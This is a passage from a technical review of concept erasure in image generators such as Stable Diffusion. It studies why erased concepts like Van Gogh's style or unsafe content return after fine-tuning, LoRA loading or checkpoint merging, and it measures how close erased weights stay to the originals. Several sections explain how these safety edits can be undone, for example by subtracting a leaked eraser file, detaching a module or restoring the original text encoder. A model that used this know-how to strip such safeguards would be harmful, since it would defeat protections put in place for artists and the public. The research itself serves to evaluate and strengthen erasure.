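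| People erased | Before training (%) | After training cross-attention (%) | After training all weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the resurgence as comparable for the two kinds of training and suggest that UCE is robust because its edit is confined to cross-attention. But there is hardly any resurgence to compare, and the run in the middle column is evidence against their explanation. It trained the same layers UCE had edited, so it should have undone the erasure if the erasure lasted only because later training missed those weights.

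For ESD, Suriyakumar and colleagues erased one celebrity, and separately Iron Man, by changing all the weights, only the cross-attention weights (ESD-x), or everything except cross-attention (ESD-u). The concepts returned less when the erasure included cross-attention, and changing the other weights as well helped only slightly. Aladawi and colleagues found the same order for golf balls, which took longer to return after ESD-x than after ESD-u. The celebrity and Iron Man are both names, which depend heavily on particular words, so cross-attention may matter less for violence or a painter's brushwork.

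They also point to how each method calculates its edit. UCE uses an exact, closed-form solution, MACE combines one with training, and ESD and SDD use training alone. On celebrities, resurgence increases in that order. MACE uses LoRA training to erase the name itself, which might explain why it is less stable than UCE. But UCE is the only purely closed-form method in the comparison, and it also edits only cross-attention, maps names directly to substitutes and has a term that protects other concepts. The experiment can't show which of these features makes it more stable.

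### Knowledge left in place

Mapping a word to a broader concept mainly changes what the model draws for that word. If UCE redirects a celebrity's name to "a person", the layers that draw faces should still be able to draw that celebrity. Textual inversion results support this, as the method recovered erased concepts in most images from UCE models. For a similar reason, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that unlearning in image classifiers should be judged by internal representations.

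*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post mainly about language models, argues that concepts return because most unlearning methods barely change the weights. The structure behind a capability survives, and reconnecting it is the easiest path for later training. This explains deliberate relearning well, because the training pictures reward the connection. It doesn't explain what drives resurgence, where a concept returns after fine-tuning on other images, because a picture of a tennis ball doesn't reward the model for reconnecting "golf ball".

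Taken alone, this view also predicts that UCE is among the least stable methods, but it is among the most stable. *The Illusion of Unlearning* singles out mapping-based methods as unstable and describes its explanation as preliminary. Its golf ball results suggest that mapping can't be the whole explanation. George and colleagues used the same substitute with UCE, MACE and SPM, yet fine-tuning raised recognition more after erasure with SPM than with UCE or MACE.

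Concepts can also return in models that take no prompts, where there is no word to reconnect to them. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted 300 memorised training pictures, one after another, from a face generator of this kind. Each update also used pictures the model was meant to keep. By the end, between 8% and 54% of the successfully deleted pictures could be recovered, depending on which of five existing deletion methods they used.

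They then asked what distinguished the pictures that returned. For each deleted picture they searched for a slightly altered version that the model could still denoise easily, and measured how far the loss dropped:

$$\text{recovery accessibility} = \frac{L(\text{picture}) - L(\text{altered picture})}{L(\text{picture})}$$

Higher scores correlated with deleted pictures reappearing later, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for how well the deletion had first worked. The correlation was moderate, between 0.23 and 0.53. Adding their method, which also suppresses the easiest nearby version, to the best existing method cut reappearance from 7.9% to 3.1%. This reduction is better evidence than the correlation alone because the method changes the suspected cause. However, the evidence concerns individual memorised pictures, and a concept such as golf balls covers a much wider range of images.

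### Repairing the neighbours

Erasure often damages related concepts, and fine-tuning that repairs this damage could also bring back the erased concept. Suppose a developer erases golf balls and the model also gets worse at drawing golf clubs and tennis balls. Fine-tuning on those subjects repairs them, and if the damage and the erasure involve the same weights, the repair partly reverses the erasure.

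*Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect such damage. Many methods map every prompt for a concept to one fixed substitute, so "a golf ball on a tee at sunrise" and "a golf ball in a bunker" get the same target, although a small change to each scene would have been enough. The edit therefore moves the model's predictions further than necessary, which does the most damage to concepts close in meaning to the erased one. The paper uses this to explain why models collapse after three to five successive erasures, so applying it to resurgence is an inference.

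The stage-by-stage golf ball results fit the idea reasonably well. George and colleagues tested their models after 4, 7 and 10 concepts. If the closest concepts came first, the first four were about golf, the next three came from other ball sports, and the last three were mostly unrelated to golf or other ball sports.

| Method | Before (%) | After golf subjects (%) | After other ball sports (%) | After unrelated objects (%) |
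|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 |
| MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Nearly all of the erased concept's return happened while the training pictures were still about golf or ball games. Training on unrelated objects added at most one point, although even ESD-u's score could have risen much further. The training order is a weakness, because each model was trained on the unrelated objects last, and later training might have less effect whatever the pictures show. Repeating the experiment in reverse order would settle this.

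### Why UCE resists

The cross-attention formula $v = W_v c$, which turns a word's vector $c$ into its value $v$, shows how training on one phrase can alter another. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, training on prompts with word vectors $c_j$ changes the erased word's value by

$$\Delta v = -\eta \sum_j g_j\,(c_j^\top c)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the value for $c_j$. The change is large when two conditions hold: the training words resemble the erased word, and the model currently makes errors on them that training has to correct. The first condition is a kind of overlap, but between prompts rather than images, and here it does affect the result. (Adam rescales the gradients, so the formula is only approximate for most real training.)

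UCE's preservation term keeps the outputs for chosen words close to the originals. If those words include the ones a user later trains on, the erasure has left little damage to repair, so training should change the edit little. ESD has no such term and does more damage to untargeted objects, so fine-tuning has more to repair. This would explain why the two methods behave so differently after the same training, and why training UCE's own layers didn't bring back any of the erased people. The explanation could hold even if UCE removed no knowledge of the image.

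Deliberate relearning also fits this pattern. Li and colleagues quickly restored Van Gogh's style to a UCE model by training a LoRA with captions that matched the erased style and pictures on which producing that style lowered the training loss. UCE therefore seems to resist fine-tuning only when the training doesn't push the model to change how it responds to the erased word.

UCE's resistance isn't complete even in the first case. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, fine-tuning UCE models on related concepts raised average recognition of three celebrities from 21% to 32%, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues saw almost no rise. Neither study reports how much each erasure had damaged the concepts used for fine-tuning. Measuring that damage first would directly test the repair explanation. If it is right, the methods that harm related concepts most should show the most resurgence after fine-tuning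 on those concepts, and little after fine-tuning on anything else.

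## How close erased and original checkpoints are

An erased checkpoint is the original checkpoint plus a change in its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \Delta$$

For the concept to return, relearning and resurgence both have to cancel enough of $\Delta$ or get around it. It is only partly true that a small change is easy to undo and a large one hard, and it depends on what "small" means.

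### Four ways to measure the change

The commonest measure compares the size of the change in a weight matrix with the size of the matrix itself:

$$\frac{\|W_{\text{erased}} - W_{\text{original}}\|_F}{\|W_{\text{original}}\|_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) could tell from the weight difference which concept a developer had erased, although the smallest relative change they observed was about one part in ten thousand.

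A small change to every weight and a large change to a few can have the same norm. Suppose a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix has weights that are all about 0.03 in size, which gives it a norm of 38.4. If every weight changes by 0.0003, the change has a norm of 0.384, or 1% of the original. If only 164 of the 1.6 million weights change, each by 0.03, the relative change is also 1%. The share of weights changed distinguishes these cases. UCE edits only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which hold about 19 million of the U-Net's 860 million weights, or 2.2%, calculated from the dimensions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. SalUn changes half of the weights by default.

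Rank counts the independent directions in a change. A rank-1 change to a cross-attention matrix reacts to only one direction in the space of word vectors and ignores everything at right angles to it. UCE's least-squares formula puts a limit on the rank of its edit. Write $M$ for the sum of $cc^\top$ over all the word vectors in the edit and preservation sets. If $M$ has an inverse, the solution works out as

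$$\Delta W = \sum_{i \in E} W^{\text{old}}(c_i^* - c_i)\,c_i^\top M^{-1}$$

Each erased vector adds one rank-1 term to the weight change, so the rank of the change can't exceed the number of erased vectors, however many concepts the developer preserves. Erasing the two vectors for "golf" and "ball" changes each matrix by at most rank 2, while the matrix itself could have a rank in the hundreds. ESD's training doesn't limit the rank of the change in this way.

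The last measure looks at behaviour. It mixes the two checkpoints in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{erased}}$$

and tests whether the mixed model still draws the concept. At $\alpha = 0$ the mixture is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the erased one.

### Why erasure stays close to the original

Erasure starts from the original weights and usually runs briefly. *Separable Multi-Concept Erasure from Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how far several methods move the weights of Stable Diffusion. Forget-Me-Not trains the model to pay less attention to the concept's name. When it was used to erase Van Gogh, doubling the training from 10 to 20 steps roughly doubled the change in the weights, from 44.18 to 86.05.

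Each number is the sum of all absolute weight changes divided by the number of layers. Zhao and colleagues don't give the size of the original weights in the same units, so the numbers are useful only for comparing methods.

| Method | Change after erasing Van Gogh | Images still classified as Van Gogh (%) | Change after erasing three painters at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not, 20 steps | 86.05 | 50.0 | 92.58 |
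| ESD | 120.8 | 32.0 | 128.4 |
| Concept ablation | 158.3 | 0.0 | 153.8 |
| G-CiRs | 43.17 | 22.8 | 58.22 |

G-CiRs, Zhao and colleagues' own method, penalises changes to the weights and stops training once the model's response to the painter's name no longer correlates with the original model's. It moved the weights about a third as far as ESD, yet left fewer recognisable Van Goghs. We therefore can't judge from the distance how well the erasure worked, let alone how long it will last.

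The desire to protect other concepts is another reason to stay close. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put this as a bound on how much the loss $L$ on retained concepts can change:

$$|L(\theta_{\text{erased}}) - L(\theta_{\text{original}})| \le \|\nabla L\|\,\|\Delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|H\|\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient at the original weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The formula is approximate because it drops higher-order terms. Lee and colleagues nudged the weights in random directions and found very little curvature near the original weights, so small changes should do little harm.

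The bound implies that a short move is fairly safe, but not that a long one must be harmful. It also explains why a short move can remove a concept while sparing the rest. The loss on Van Gogh pictures has its own gradient and curvature, and erasure moves the weights in a direction that raises that loss steeply. Random changes to the weights reveal little about the effect of moving in that direction.

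Larger weight changes did go with damage to the model in Lee and colleagues' experiments. They used concept ablation to erase twelve concepts one after another, each time starting from the last erased model. The weights drifted further from the original with every request, and by the end the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures. When they erased all the concepts together from the original, the distance stayed nearly constant as the number of concepts grew. Zhao and colleagues' table shows the same pattern for ESD and concept ablation, where erasing three painters moved the weights about as far as erasing one.

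More training doesn't fully explain the drift. In a controlled run, Lee and colleagues stopped each erasure as soon as it reached 99% success. Erasing one concept took 300 to 400 steps. Erasing six took 2,100 steps in total, whether one at a time or all together, but the one-at-a-time model still ended up further from the original. A developer who erases concepts as removal requests arrive will therefore publish checkpoints further from the original. If those checkpoints are more resistant to relearning, some of the extra resistance may just be damage to the model.

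### Along the straight line

Lee and colleagues also mixed original and erased checkpoints as described above. As $\alpha$ rose from 0, pictures of the target concept looked unchanged, and a classifier's accuracy in recognising it stayed near 100% over most of the range. Accuracy then dropped abruptly to 0% at a point that differed between concepts. Lee and colleagues report this pattern for many concepts and call erasure "all-or-nothing".

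The text doesn't specify which erasure method or concepts this test used. The paper's main experiments apply concept ablation to painting styles and everyday objects, so the test probably used some of these. The model in those experiments is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 objects with more than 98% accuracy.

If the drop for golf balls comes at $\alpha = 0.8$, golf balls would reappear in a model only a fifth of the way back from the erased checkpoint to the original. A drop this close to the erased checkpoint is more likely if the developer stops training as soon as the concept disappears from test pictures, as Lee and colleagues did in their controlled run, because the published checkpoint is then just past the drop.

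It is a little odd that the change is so sudden, because the mixture itself is smooth. In a cross-attention layer, the value for an erased word is

$$v(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,W_v^{\text{original}}c + \alpha\,W_v^{\text{erased}}c$$

so at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is exactly halfway between the old value and the new one. But the model then denoises for many steps, and guidance exaggerates whatever the prompt contributes at each of them. A half-strength golf ball could easily come out as a whole one. The classifier also has to give a single label, which makes a gradual change look sharper, although Lee and colleagues report that the pictures themselves hardly changed before the drop.

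Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found a similar threshold in language models. Little forgetting occurred for most of the way from the original model to the unlearned one. The models stopped repeating the removed text word for word before they lost the knowledge in it. A mixed model could therefore pass a test for one kind of forgetting and fail a test for another, and some evidence suggests that image models do the same.

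### Adding and subtracting changes

That evidence comes from erasure by task vector. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first fine-tune Stable Diffusion on pictures of a concept with an empty caption, so that it draws more Van Gogh whatever the prompt. They then subtract a multiple of the resulting task vector from the original weights:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{erased}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - s\,\tau$$

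The strength $s$ sets how far the model moves along this line. At moderate strengths, the model stopped drawing the concept when prompted with its name, but textual inversion could still bring it back. At higher strengths, textual inversion failed too. The point at which a concept disappears therefore depends on the test. Lee and colleagues' drop to 0% shows only where ordinary prompts stop working. For other inputs, the drop might come later, or only beyond the erased checkpoint.

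Within this one method, moving the checkpoint further from the original makes it more resistant, at least to searches for new inputs. But stronger edits made the model worse at unrelated concepts, such as garbage trucks and Picasso's style. Pham and colleagues reduced the harm by leaving some U-Net blocks unedited, and the best choice of blocks varied with the concept.

They argue that the method works better because it doesn't depend on any prompt. In a toy model that drew handwritten digits, they erased the zero and then tried a grid of inputs covering the whole prompt space. After erasure by ordinary fine-tuning, some inputs still produced a zero with high probability, while subtracting the task vector lowered the probability across the grid. They didn't test whether further training brings the concept back. It might, since $\tau$ came from fine-tuning on Van Gogh, and a user who fine-tunes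 the erased model on Van Gogh may push its weights back in much the same direction.

Like Li and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues want erasure to be reversible. Their SepME method stores a separate weight change for each concept. For Van Gogh, Cezanne and Picasso, the erased model is

$$\theta_{\text{original}} + \Delta_{\text{Van Gogh}} + \Delta_{\text{Cezanne}} + \Delta_{\text{Picasso}}$$

and leaving out one term should bring back one painter. This works only if the changes don't interfere. SepME edits the key and value matrices in cross-attention, and it requires the change for Van Gogh to have no effect on the word vectors for the other two painters or on the empty prompt:

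$$\Delta W_{\text{Van Gogh}}\,c_{\text{Cezanne}} = \Delta W_{\text{Van Gogh}}\,c_{\text{Picasso}} = \Delta W_{\text{Van Gogh}}\,c_{\text{empty}} = 0$$

The method computes all the directions that meet this condition and trains only combinations of them. Zhao and colleagues then trained the three changes separately, added them up, and compared the result with the sum of three changes from concept ablation. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised each painter.

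| Painter | SepME, all three changes (%) | SepME, own change left out (%) | Concept ablation, all three changes (%) | Concept ablation, own change left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 30.8 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| Cezanne | 32.0 | 100.0 | 14.4 | 68.0 |
| Picasso | 0.0 | 100.0 | 5.2 | 60.0 |

Leaving out one painter's change restores that painter's style almost completely with SepME, whereas with concept ablation the changes for the other two painters still suppress it about a third of the time. SepME's erasure is weaker in exchange, since the classifier still detects Van Gogh and Cezanne in nearly a third of the images when all three changes are in place.

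A developer who uses SepME has to keep the separate files private, because anyone who obtains the Van Gogh file can subtract it from the erased model and restore the style without any training.

### Inputs that work in both models

Two checkpoints can also be close in how they respond to the same inputs. Pham and colleagues searched for word vectors, at various distances from the vector for Van Gogh's name, that produce his style. In the original model, they found such vectors over a wide range of distances. After erasure with ESD, vectors close to the name no longer produced the style, but those further away still did. ESD seems to have changed the model's response to vectors in a small region around the name and left much of the rest of its responses unchanged.

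Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report a related result for harmful content. They found an embedding for the erased concept in an erased model, and it also produced the concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They conclude that the two models still share part of their embedding space.

They demonstrate this with a single example, which is thin evidence. A second test supports it somewhat. They took an embedding from one erased checkpoint and used it in three others to steer images away from the content. The three differed in how strongly the erasure had changed them. This blocked between 90.5% and 100% of the test images, compared with 44.2% to 89.7% for erasure alone. The embedding must have had much the same meaning in all of these models, or steering away from it wouldn't have helped.

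### Whether distance predicts resistance

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues report that two properties predicted how well their image classifiers resisted relearning: the distance between the original and unlearned weights, and whether the loss rises sharply somewhere along the straight line between them (a barrier). They propose methods that use these properties to make unlearning last. Their classifiers unlearned particular training images, and a generator that has lost a whole concept may behave quite differently.

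Cheng and Amiri's study also leaves out image generators. It covers language models and classifiers of photographs, biomedical text and image-text pairs, and it doesn't test whether distance from the original predicts resistance. But it found that on a smooth path between two unlearned language models, scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely moved, while a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and 100. Nearby checkpoints can therefore score about the same on ordinary tests and still differ greatly in other ways.

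Cheng and Amiri also found that averaging several models along such a path made a language model more resistant when they fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia text. They attribute this to the flatter loss around the averaged model. Two models equally far from the original could differ in how flat the loss is around them.

In image generators, UCE's edit touches about 2% of the U-Net's weights and has a very low rank, yet when the edit works, it withstands ordinary fine-tuning better than ESD's. This doesn't clearly contradict the idea that concepts return more easily in checkpoints closer to the original, because a low-rank change in few weights can still have a large norm, and the fine-tuning studies don't report the norms. But UCE's erasure failed quickly when Li and colleagues trained a LoRA on Van Gogh's style. A single measure of distance from the original can't predict both UCE's resistance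 to ordinary fine-tuning and its weakness against this LoRA.

The direction of the later training has to matter as well. Let $u$ be the weight change from fine-tuning. The part of the erasure that it cancels along the straight line is

$$p = -\frac{\langle u, \Delta\rangle}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

where $\langle u, \Delta\rangle$ multiplies matching weights and adds up the products. Take a model with two weights, in which erasure changed the first by 0.4, so $\Delta = (0.4, 0)$. Fine-tuning then changes them by $u = (-0.1, 0.5)$. This gives $p = 0.04/0.16 = 0.25$, so a quarter of the erasure is gone, and a concept that disappears at $\alpha = 0.8$ would be back. Meanwhile the distance from the original has grown from 0.4 to 0.58. (The example ignores any effect of the second weight on the concept.) A concept can return while the model as a whole moves further from the original.

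The same calculation fits the earlier explanation that UCE resists because its preservation term leaves fine-tuning little to repair. For a value matrix trained by plain gradient descent, with word vectors $c_j$ and gradients $g_j$ as before, the overlap with the erasure is

$$\langle u, \Delta W\rangle = -\eta\sum_j g_j^\top\,\Delta W\,c_j$$

The preservation term keeps $\Delta W c_j$ close to zero for every word on its list, so training on those words barely moves the weights back along the line toward the original checkpoint, however small the edit is. Training on the erased phrase does move them back, because $\Delta W c$ is large for that phrase by design.

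This covers only one step in one kind of layer. Nobody seems to have measured $p$ in a real erased generator, although measuring it requires only the original, erased and fine-tuned checkpoints, which any team studying resurgence already has.

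## How LoRAs and merged checkpoints carry a concept between models

A user can change an erased model without training anything, by loading someone else's LoRA or merging the model with another checkpoint. Both operations add numbers to the weights, so both could cancel part of an erasure. But hardly anyone has tested this on erased image models, and much of the argument relies on arithmetic and on experiments that moved other kinds of add-ons between related models.

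### Why an add-on fits more than one checkpoint

A LoRA file contains the thin matrices $B$ and $D$ for each layer it changes, and no copy of the underlying model. When a user loads it onto a checkpoint whose weight matrix is $W'$, that layer computes

$$(W' + BD)x = W'x + BDx$$

The last term doesn't depend on $W'$. If the layer receives the same input $x$ in two checkpoints, the LoRA adds the same vector to its output in both. Checkpoints with a common ancestor usually give the layer nearly the same input, because fine-tuning leaves most of the model's internal features unchanged.

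Separately trained models don't share this layout. The twelfth number in a layer's input might respond to round shapes in one model and to grass in another, so a LoRA made for the first would react to the wrong thing in the second. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) calls this a problem of "incompatible internal coordinates". Merging whole checkpoints also requires a shared layout. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing two networks' weights preserved their accuracy if the networks shared part of their training.

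An erased model is similar to the original, so LoRAs made for the original should load onto it and mostly work. Whether a LoRA brings back the erased concept probably depends on what it had to learn. For example, a LoRA trained on the original model to paint golf balls in watercolour only had to learn the style, because the model could already draw golf balls. On a model with golf balls erased, that LoRA may not bring them back. A LoRA trained for the same task on the erased model also has to teach it to draw golf balls or reactivate what it retains of the concept.

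The Van Gogh LoRAs that Li and colleagues trained are of this second kind. The erased model's weights stayed frozen, so the LoRA alone restored the style. But the researchers trained and tested each LoRA on the same erased model, so the experiment doesn't show that a LoRA can carry the style from one checkpoint to another.

A LoRA trained on harmless pictures may still reverse an erasure. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim and colleagues erased unsafe content with one LoRA and then trained a second on harmless cartoon pictures. Subtracting the second LoRA from the original model reduced the unsafe content somewhat, so they suspect it had learned roughly the inverse of the first. Their evidence is a few example images. If they're right, someone else who loads the second LoRA onto another copy of the erased model could undo the erasure without knowing it.

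The same paper gives a harmless example from FLUX.1. Artists' signatures appeared in 3% of pictures that should have had them before LoRA training on cartoons without signatures, and in 25% after. FLUX's developer hasn't published what it suppressed, so this may not be the return of an erased concept. But anyone who downloaded that LoRA would also get the signatures.

### When the add-on doesn't fit

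The simplest reason a LoRA fails to carry a concept to another model is a mismatch in architecture, though this can sometimes be overcome. SSD-1B is a distilled version of SDXL, a smaller model trained to imitate it. According to *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), users can't apply SDXL LoRAs to SSD-1B directly. The paper proposes a way to convert them without retraining, using the strong correlations between corresponding layers of the two models. *LoRA-X* (2025) instead proposes a special adapter designed to be transferred. In its sample images, this adapter kept a style called "BlueFire" when moved between versions of Stable Diffusion, while an ordinary LoRA lost it.

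A different text encoder causes a similar problem. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents each token with 768 numbers and Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses 1,024, so a LoRA for the first model's cross-attention has the wrong shape for the second. If the encoder has the same shape but a developer has edited it, as with AdvUnlearn, the LoRA loads but receives word vectors that differ from those it was trained on.

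Kim and Qi point out that an edited text encoder can be moved to another model that uses the same CLIP encoder. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) tested this in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* with HiRM, an erasure method that changes only the encoder's first block. Putting the edited encoder into FLUX cut sexual content from about 88% of images to between 38% and 44% on three sets of adversarial prompts, but only from 4.49% to 3.23% on a more ordinary benchmark. So much may have remained because FLUX also processes prompts with a second encoder, T5, which the edit didn't change.

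Heavy retraining is harder to assess because the LoRA's matrices still fit the model's layers. The LoRA's effect should weaken as fine-tuning changes the features it depends on, but nobody seems to have established how much retraining that takes.

### Two ways of merging

The commoner merge is a weighted average of checkpoints $A$ and $B$, in which $m$ is the share of $B$:

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-m)A + mB$$

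The other starts with $A$ and adds what distinguishes $B$ from a third checkpoint $C$:

$$\theta_{\text{difference}} = A + \lambda(B - C)$$

As an invented example, a weight might be 0.80 in the original model and 0.70 in the erased model. Averaging the two models evenly gives 0.75. A LoRA that adds 0.03 to this weight gives 0.83 on the original model and 0.73 on the erased one.

People usually merge models to combine features. Suppose a weight is 0.80 in the original model and 0.70 in the erased one, and fine-tuning the original on watercolours raises it to 0.82. Averaging the watercolour model evenly with the erased one gives 0.76. Adding the full difference between the watercolour model and the original to the erased model gives 0.70 + (0.82 − 0.80) = 0.72.

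The two results treat the erasure very differently. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, and $\Delta$ and $u$ as before for the changes from erasure and from the watercolour training, the merges are

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = \theta_0 + (1-m)\Delta + mu, \qquad \theta_{\text{difference}} = \theta_0 + \Delta + \lambda u$$

An even average keeps half of the erasure, whereas adding the difference keeps all of it, unless the watercolour training happens to counteract it. But if the user subtracts the erased model instead of the original, $C$ equals $A$ and the formula becomes a weighted average with $m = \lambda$. At full strength, $\lambda = 1$, it returns the watercolour model with none of the erasure left.

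### What one weight can't show

A weight of 0.75 puts the model's parameters halfway back to the original. Earlier tests on mixtures of original and erased checkpoints found that the concept disappears abruptly, so a halfway model could still produce nearly every golf ball requested, or none. Those tests followed a straight line between the two checkpoints. Merging with a watercolour model moves the parameters off that line, so the tests may not predict the result.

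The LoRA's 0.73 is no easier to interpret. It is closer to the original than 0.70 is, but a LoRA for teapots could cause the same small shift by chance. A LoRA that restores golf balls could even lower this weight and restore them by changing others, because a picture depends on millions of weights acting together.

To test whether a LoRA restores golf balls, a researcher would prompt the original and the erased model for several hundred golf ball images, each with and without the LoRA, using the same prompts and random starting noise. If a classifier found golf balls in 2% of the erased model's images without the LoRA, 60% with it and 3% with an unrelated LoRA, the first LoRA would clearly have brought them back. Loading it onto a comparable filtered model would help show whether the LoRA contained the concept itself or reactivated what remained in the erased model. For a merge, the researcher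 would repeat the count at several values of $m$ and also check some objects that were not erased, since a bad merge can damage everything the model generates.

### Moving erasers between community checkpoints

The most direct test of moving add-ons between relatives uses add-ons that erase. Lyu and colleagues trained SPM modules on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them to version 1.5 and three of the most downloaded community checkpoints, including Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8, without any retraining. With several modules attached, a layer of the new model computes

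$$y = \widetilde{W}x + \sum_c \gamma_c\,(v_{\text{reg},c}^\top x)\,v_{\text{sig},c}$$

Here $\widetilde{W}$ is the new model's weight matrix and $c$ runs over the erased concepts. The factor $\gamma_c$ is either the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept or the share of the concept's tokens that occur in the prompt, whichever is larger. A long prompt about a night sky in Van Gogh's style has a similarity of only 0.46, but it contains his whole name, so the module runs at full strength.

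In sample images, the modules suppressed their targets on the new models and left other subjects largely unchanged. But some community models tend to turn everything into people, and when a module removed human-like cats from their pictures, people who still had cat ears often appeared instead. A module for one kind of unsafe content worked on version 1.4 but failed on a community checkpoint until Lyu and colleagues doubled its strength.

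Lyu and colleagues give no erasure scores for the transferred modules. Even on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SPM erased less completely than ESD. After each method had erased Snoopy, CLIP still matched about 80% of SPM's images to the label "Snoopy" over an empty prompt, compared with 22% of ESD's. An image can easily count as Snoopy on that test, and Lyu and colleagues judge the erasure sufficient from the pictures, but the scores don't show how much effect a module loses when it is moved to another model. The receiving models are also all close relatives of version 1.4. SPM worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL too, but those were new erasures, not transfers.

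The main benefit of sharing a module between models is that it saves compute. SPM takes 1.2 GPU-hours per concept however many models use the module, whereas ESD takes 0.7 GPU-hours per concept for every model. Erasing 20 concepts from five models and generating 60 images with each model takes 24.5 GPU-hours with SPM, 70.25 with ESD and 40.25 with concept ablation. For a single model, ESD would need less training time, at 14 GPU-hours compared with 24 for SPM. Attaching 20 SPM modules also doubles the time per image from three seconds to six.

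The formula doesn't require a module to erase a concept, so a module that adds golf balls should move between these checkpoints in the same way. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Lyu and colleagues didn't test it.

### Erasers that a user can leave out

SPM and Receler erase a concept only while their modules stay attached, so a user who has the checkpoint can leave the module off and use the original model. The same goes for *UnGuide* (2025), which trains its eraser as a LoRA while the base weights stay fixed. *Safety Alignment Backfires* recommends detaching the eraser during fine-tuning and reattaching it before generating images, but a user with access to the weights can skip reattaching it.

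A developer can prevent this by adding a LoRA eraser to the weights and publishing only the merged weights. In the one-weight example, the eraser is −0.10 and the published weight is 0.70. As with SepME, the developer must keep the eraser file private, because anyone who has it can subtract −0.10 and recover the original 0.80. Lyu and colleagues publish their trained modules, which makes sense for sharing erasers but wouldn't suit this use.

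SPM also loses something when a developer builds it in permanently, because a fixed weight can't change with the prompt as $\gamma_c$ does. In a test that erased Mickey Mouse, switching off the prompt-dependent factor raised the change in pictures of Snoopy from 31.28 to 50.33. (The measure is FID, which compares two sets of images and is zero if they match.)

Erasure in the text encoder is just as easy to undo. HiRM leaves the U-Net unchanged, and the original CLIP encoder is public, so putting that encoder back restores the original model completely. Lee, Kim and Hwang intend HiRM for services and platforms that control the deployment, where a separate eraser makes sense because users can't remove it.

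### Tests on erased models

The closest published test of loading an existing LoRA is in the HiRM paper. Uichan Lee and colleagues took models from which UCE, MACE or HiRM had erased dogs, then added a LoRA that makes pictures more attractive. All three methods still suppressed dogs in the sample images. This suggests that adding a LoRA doesn't necessarily undo an erasure, but the paper gives no scores for this test, and the LoRA had no particular connection with dogs.

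The UCE and MACE images did show damage to other subjects. A cat's pose changed with UCE, and the cat disappeared with MACE. The LoRA may have had nothing to do with the change in pose, since on the paper's benchmark other objects stayed recognisable only 39% of the time after UCE erased one. For MACE the figure was 98.5%, so the missing cat could be an effect of combining MACE with the LoRA or just an unlucky example.

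Other experiments merge erasers with one another. The HiRM paper averages six LoRAs, each trained to erase one painting style. The merged model avoided the erased styles 88.33% of the time, compared with about 96% for a single erasure. That is surprisingly good, because a plain average leaves each eraser at a sixth of its strength. The six probably reinforced one another, as they all push style words away from their usual meaning. Consistent with this, recognition of other styles fell to 65.56%, while recognition of objects stayed at 98.8%. Averaging with an unerased model is likely to weaken an erasure more, because the unerased model contains no changes that reinforce it.

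The team also took a U-Net from which another method, SPEED, had erased 50 celebrities and combined it with a text encoder edited to remove sexual content. Recognition of the erased people barely changed, from 3.46% to 3.64%, but recognition of people the model was meant to keep fell from 88.48% to 79.30%. In their study of successive erasures, Justin Lee and colleagues merged models that had each lost a different concept. The merged model stayed closer to the original than a model that had the concepts erased one after another, and it preserved unrelated abilities better.

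*Diffusion Soup* (2024) averages models trained on separate parts of a dataset and removes a part by leaving its model out of the average. This lowered Image Reward, a score for how well people would like the pictures, by at most 0.01, from 0.45 to 0.44. By the same arithmetic, adding the omitted model back to the average would restore what it had contributed. But leaving a model out can't remove anything already learned by the model they all started from, so this is a weak way to erase a concept like golf balls.

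None of these studies merges an erased model with an ordinary fine-tuned checkpoint and counts how often the erased concept returns. There also seems to be no published test that loads an existing LoRA for a concept onto a model from which a developer has erased that concept. The formula implies that an even average halves the erasure, but that golf balls would come back is only a reasonable guess. Both experiments would take little work, because the checkpoints and LoRAs already exist and a researcher would only have to generate and score the images.

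### One person trains and others download

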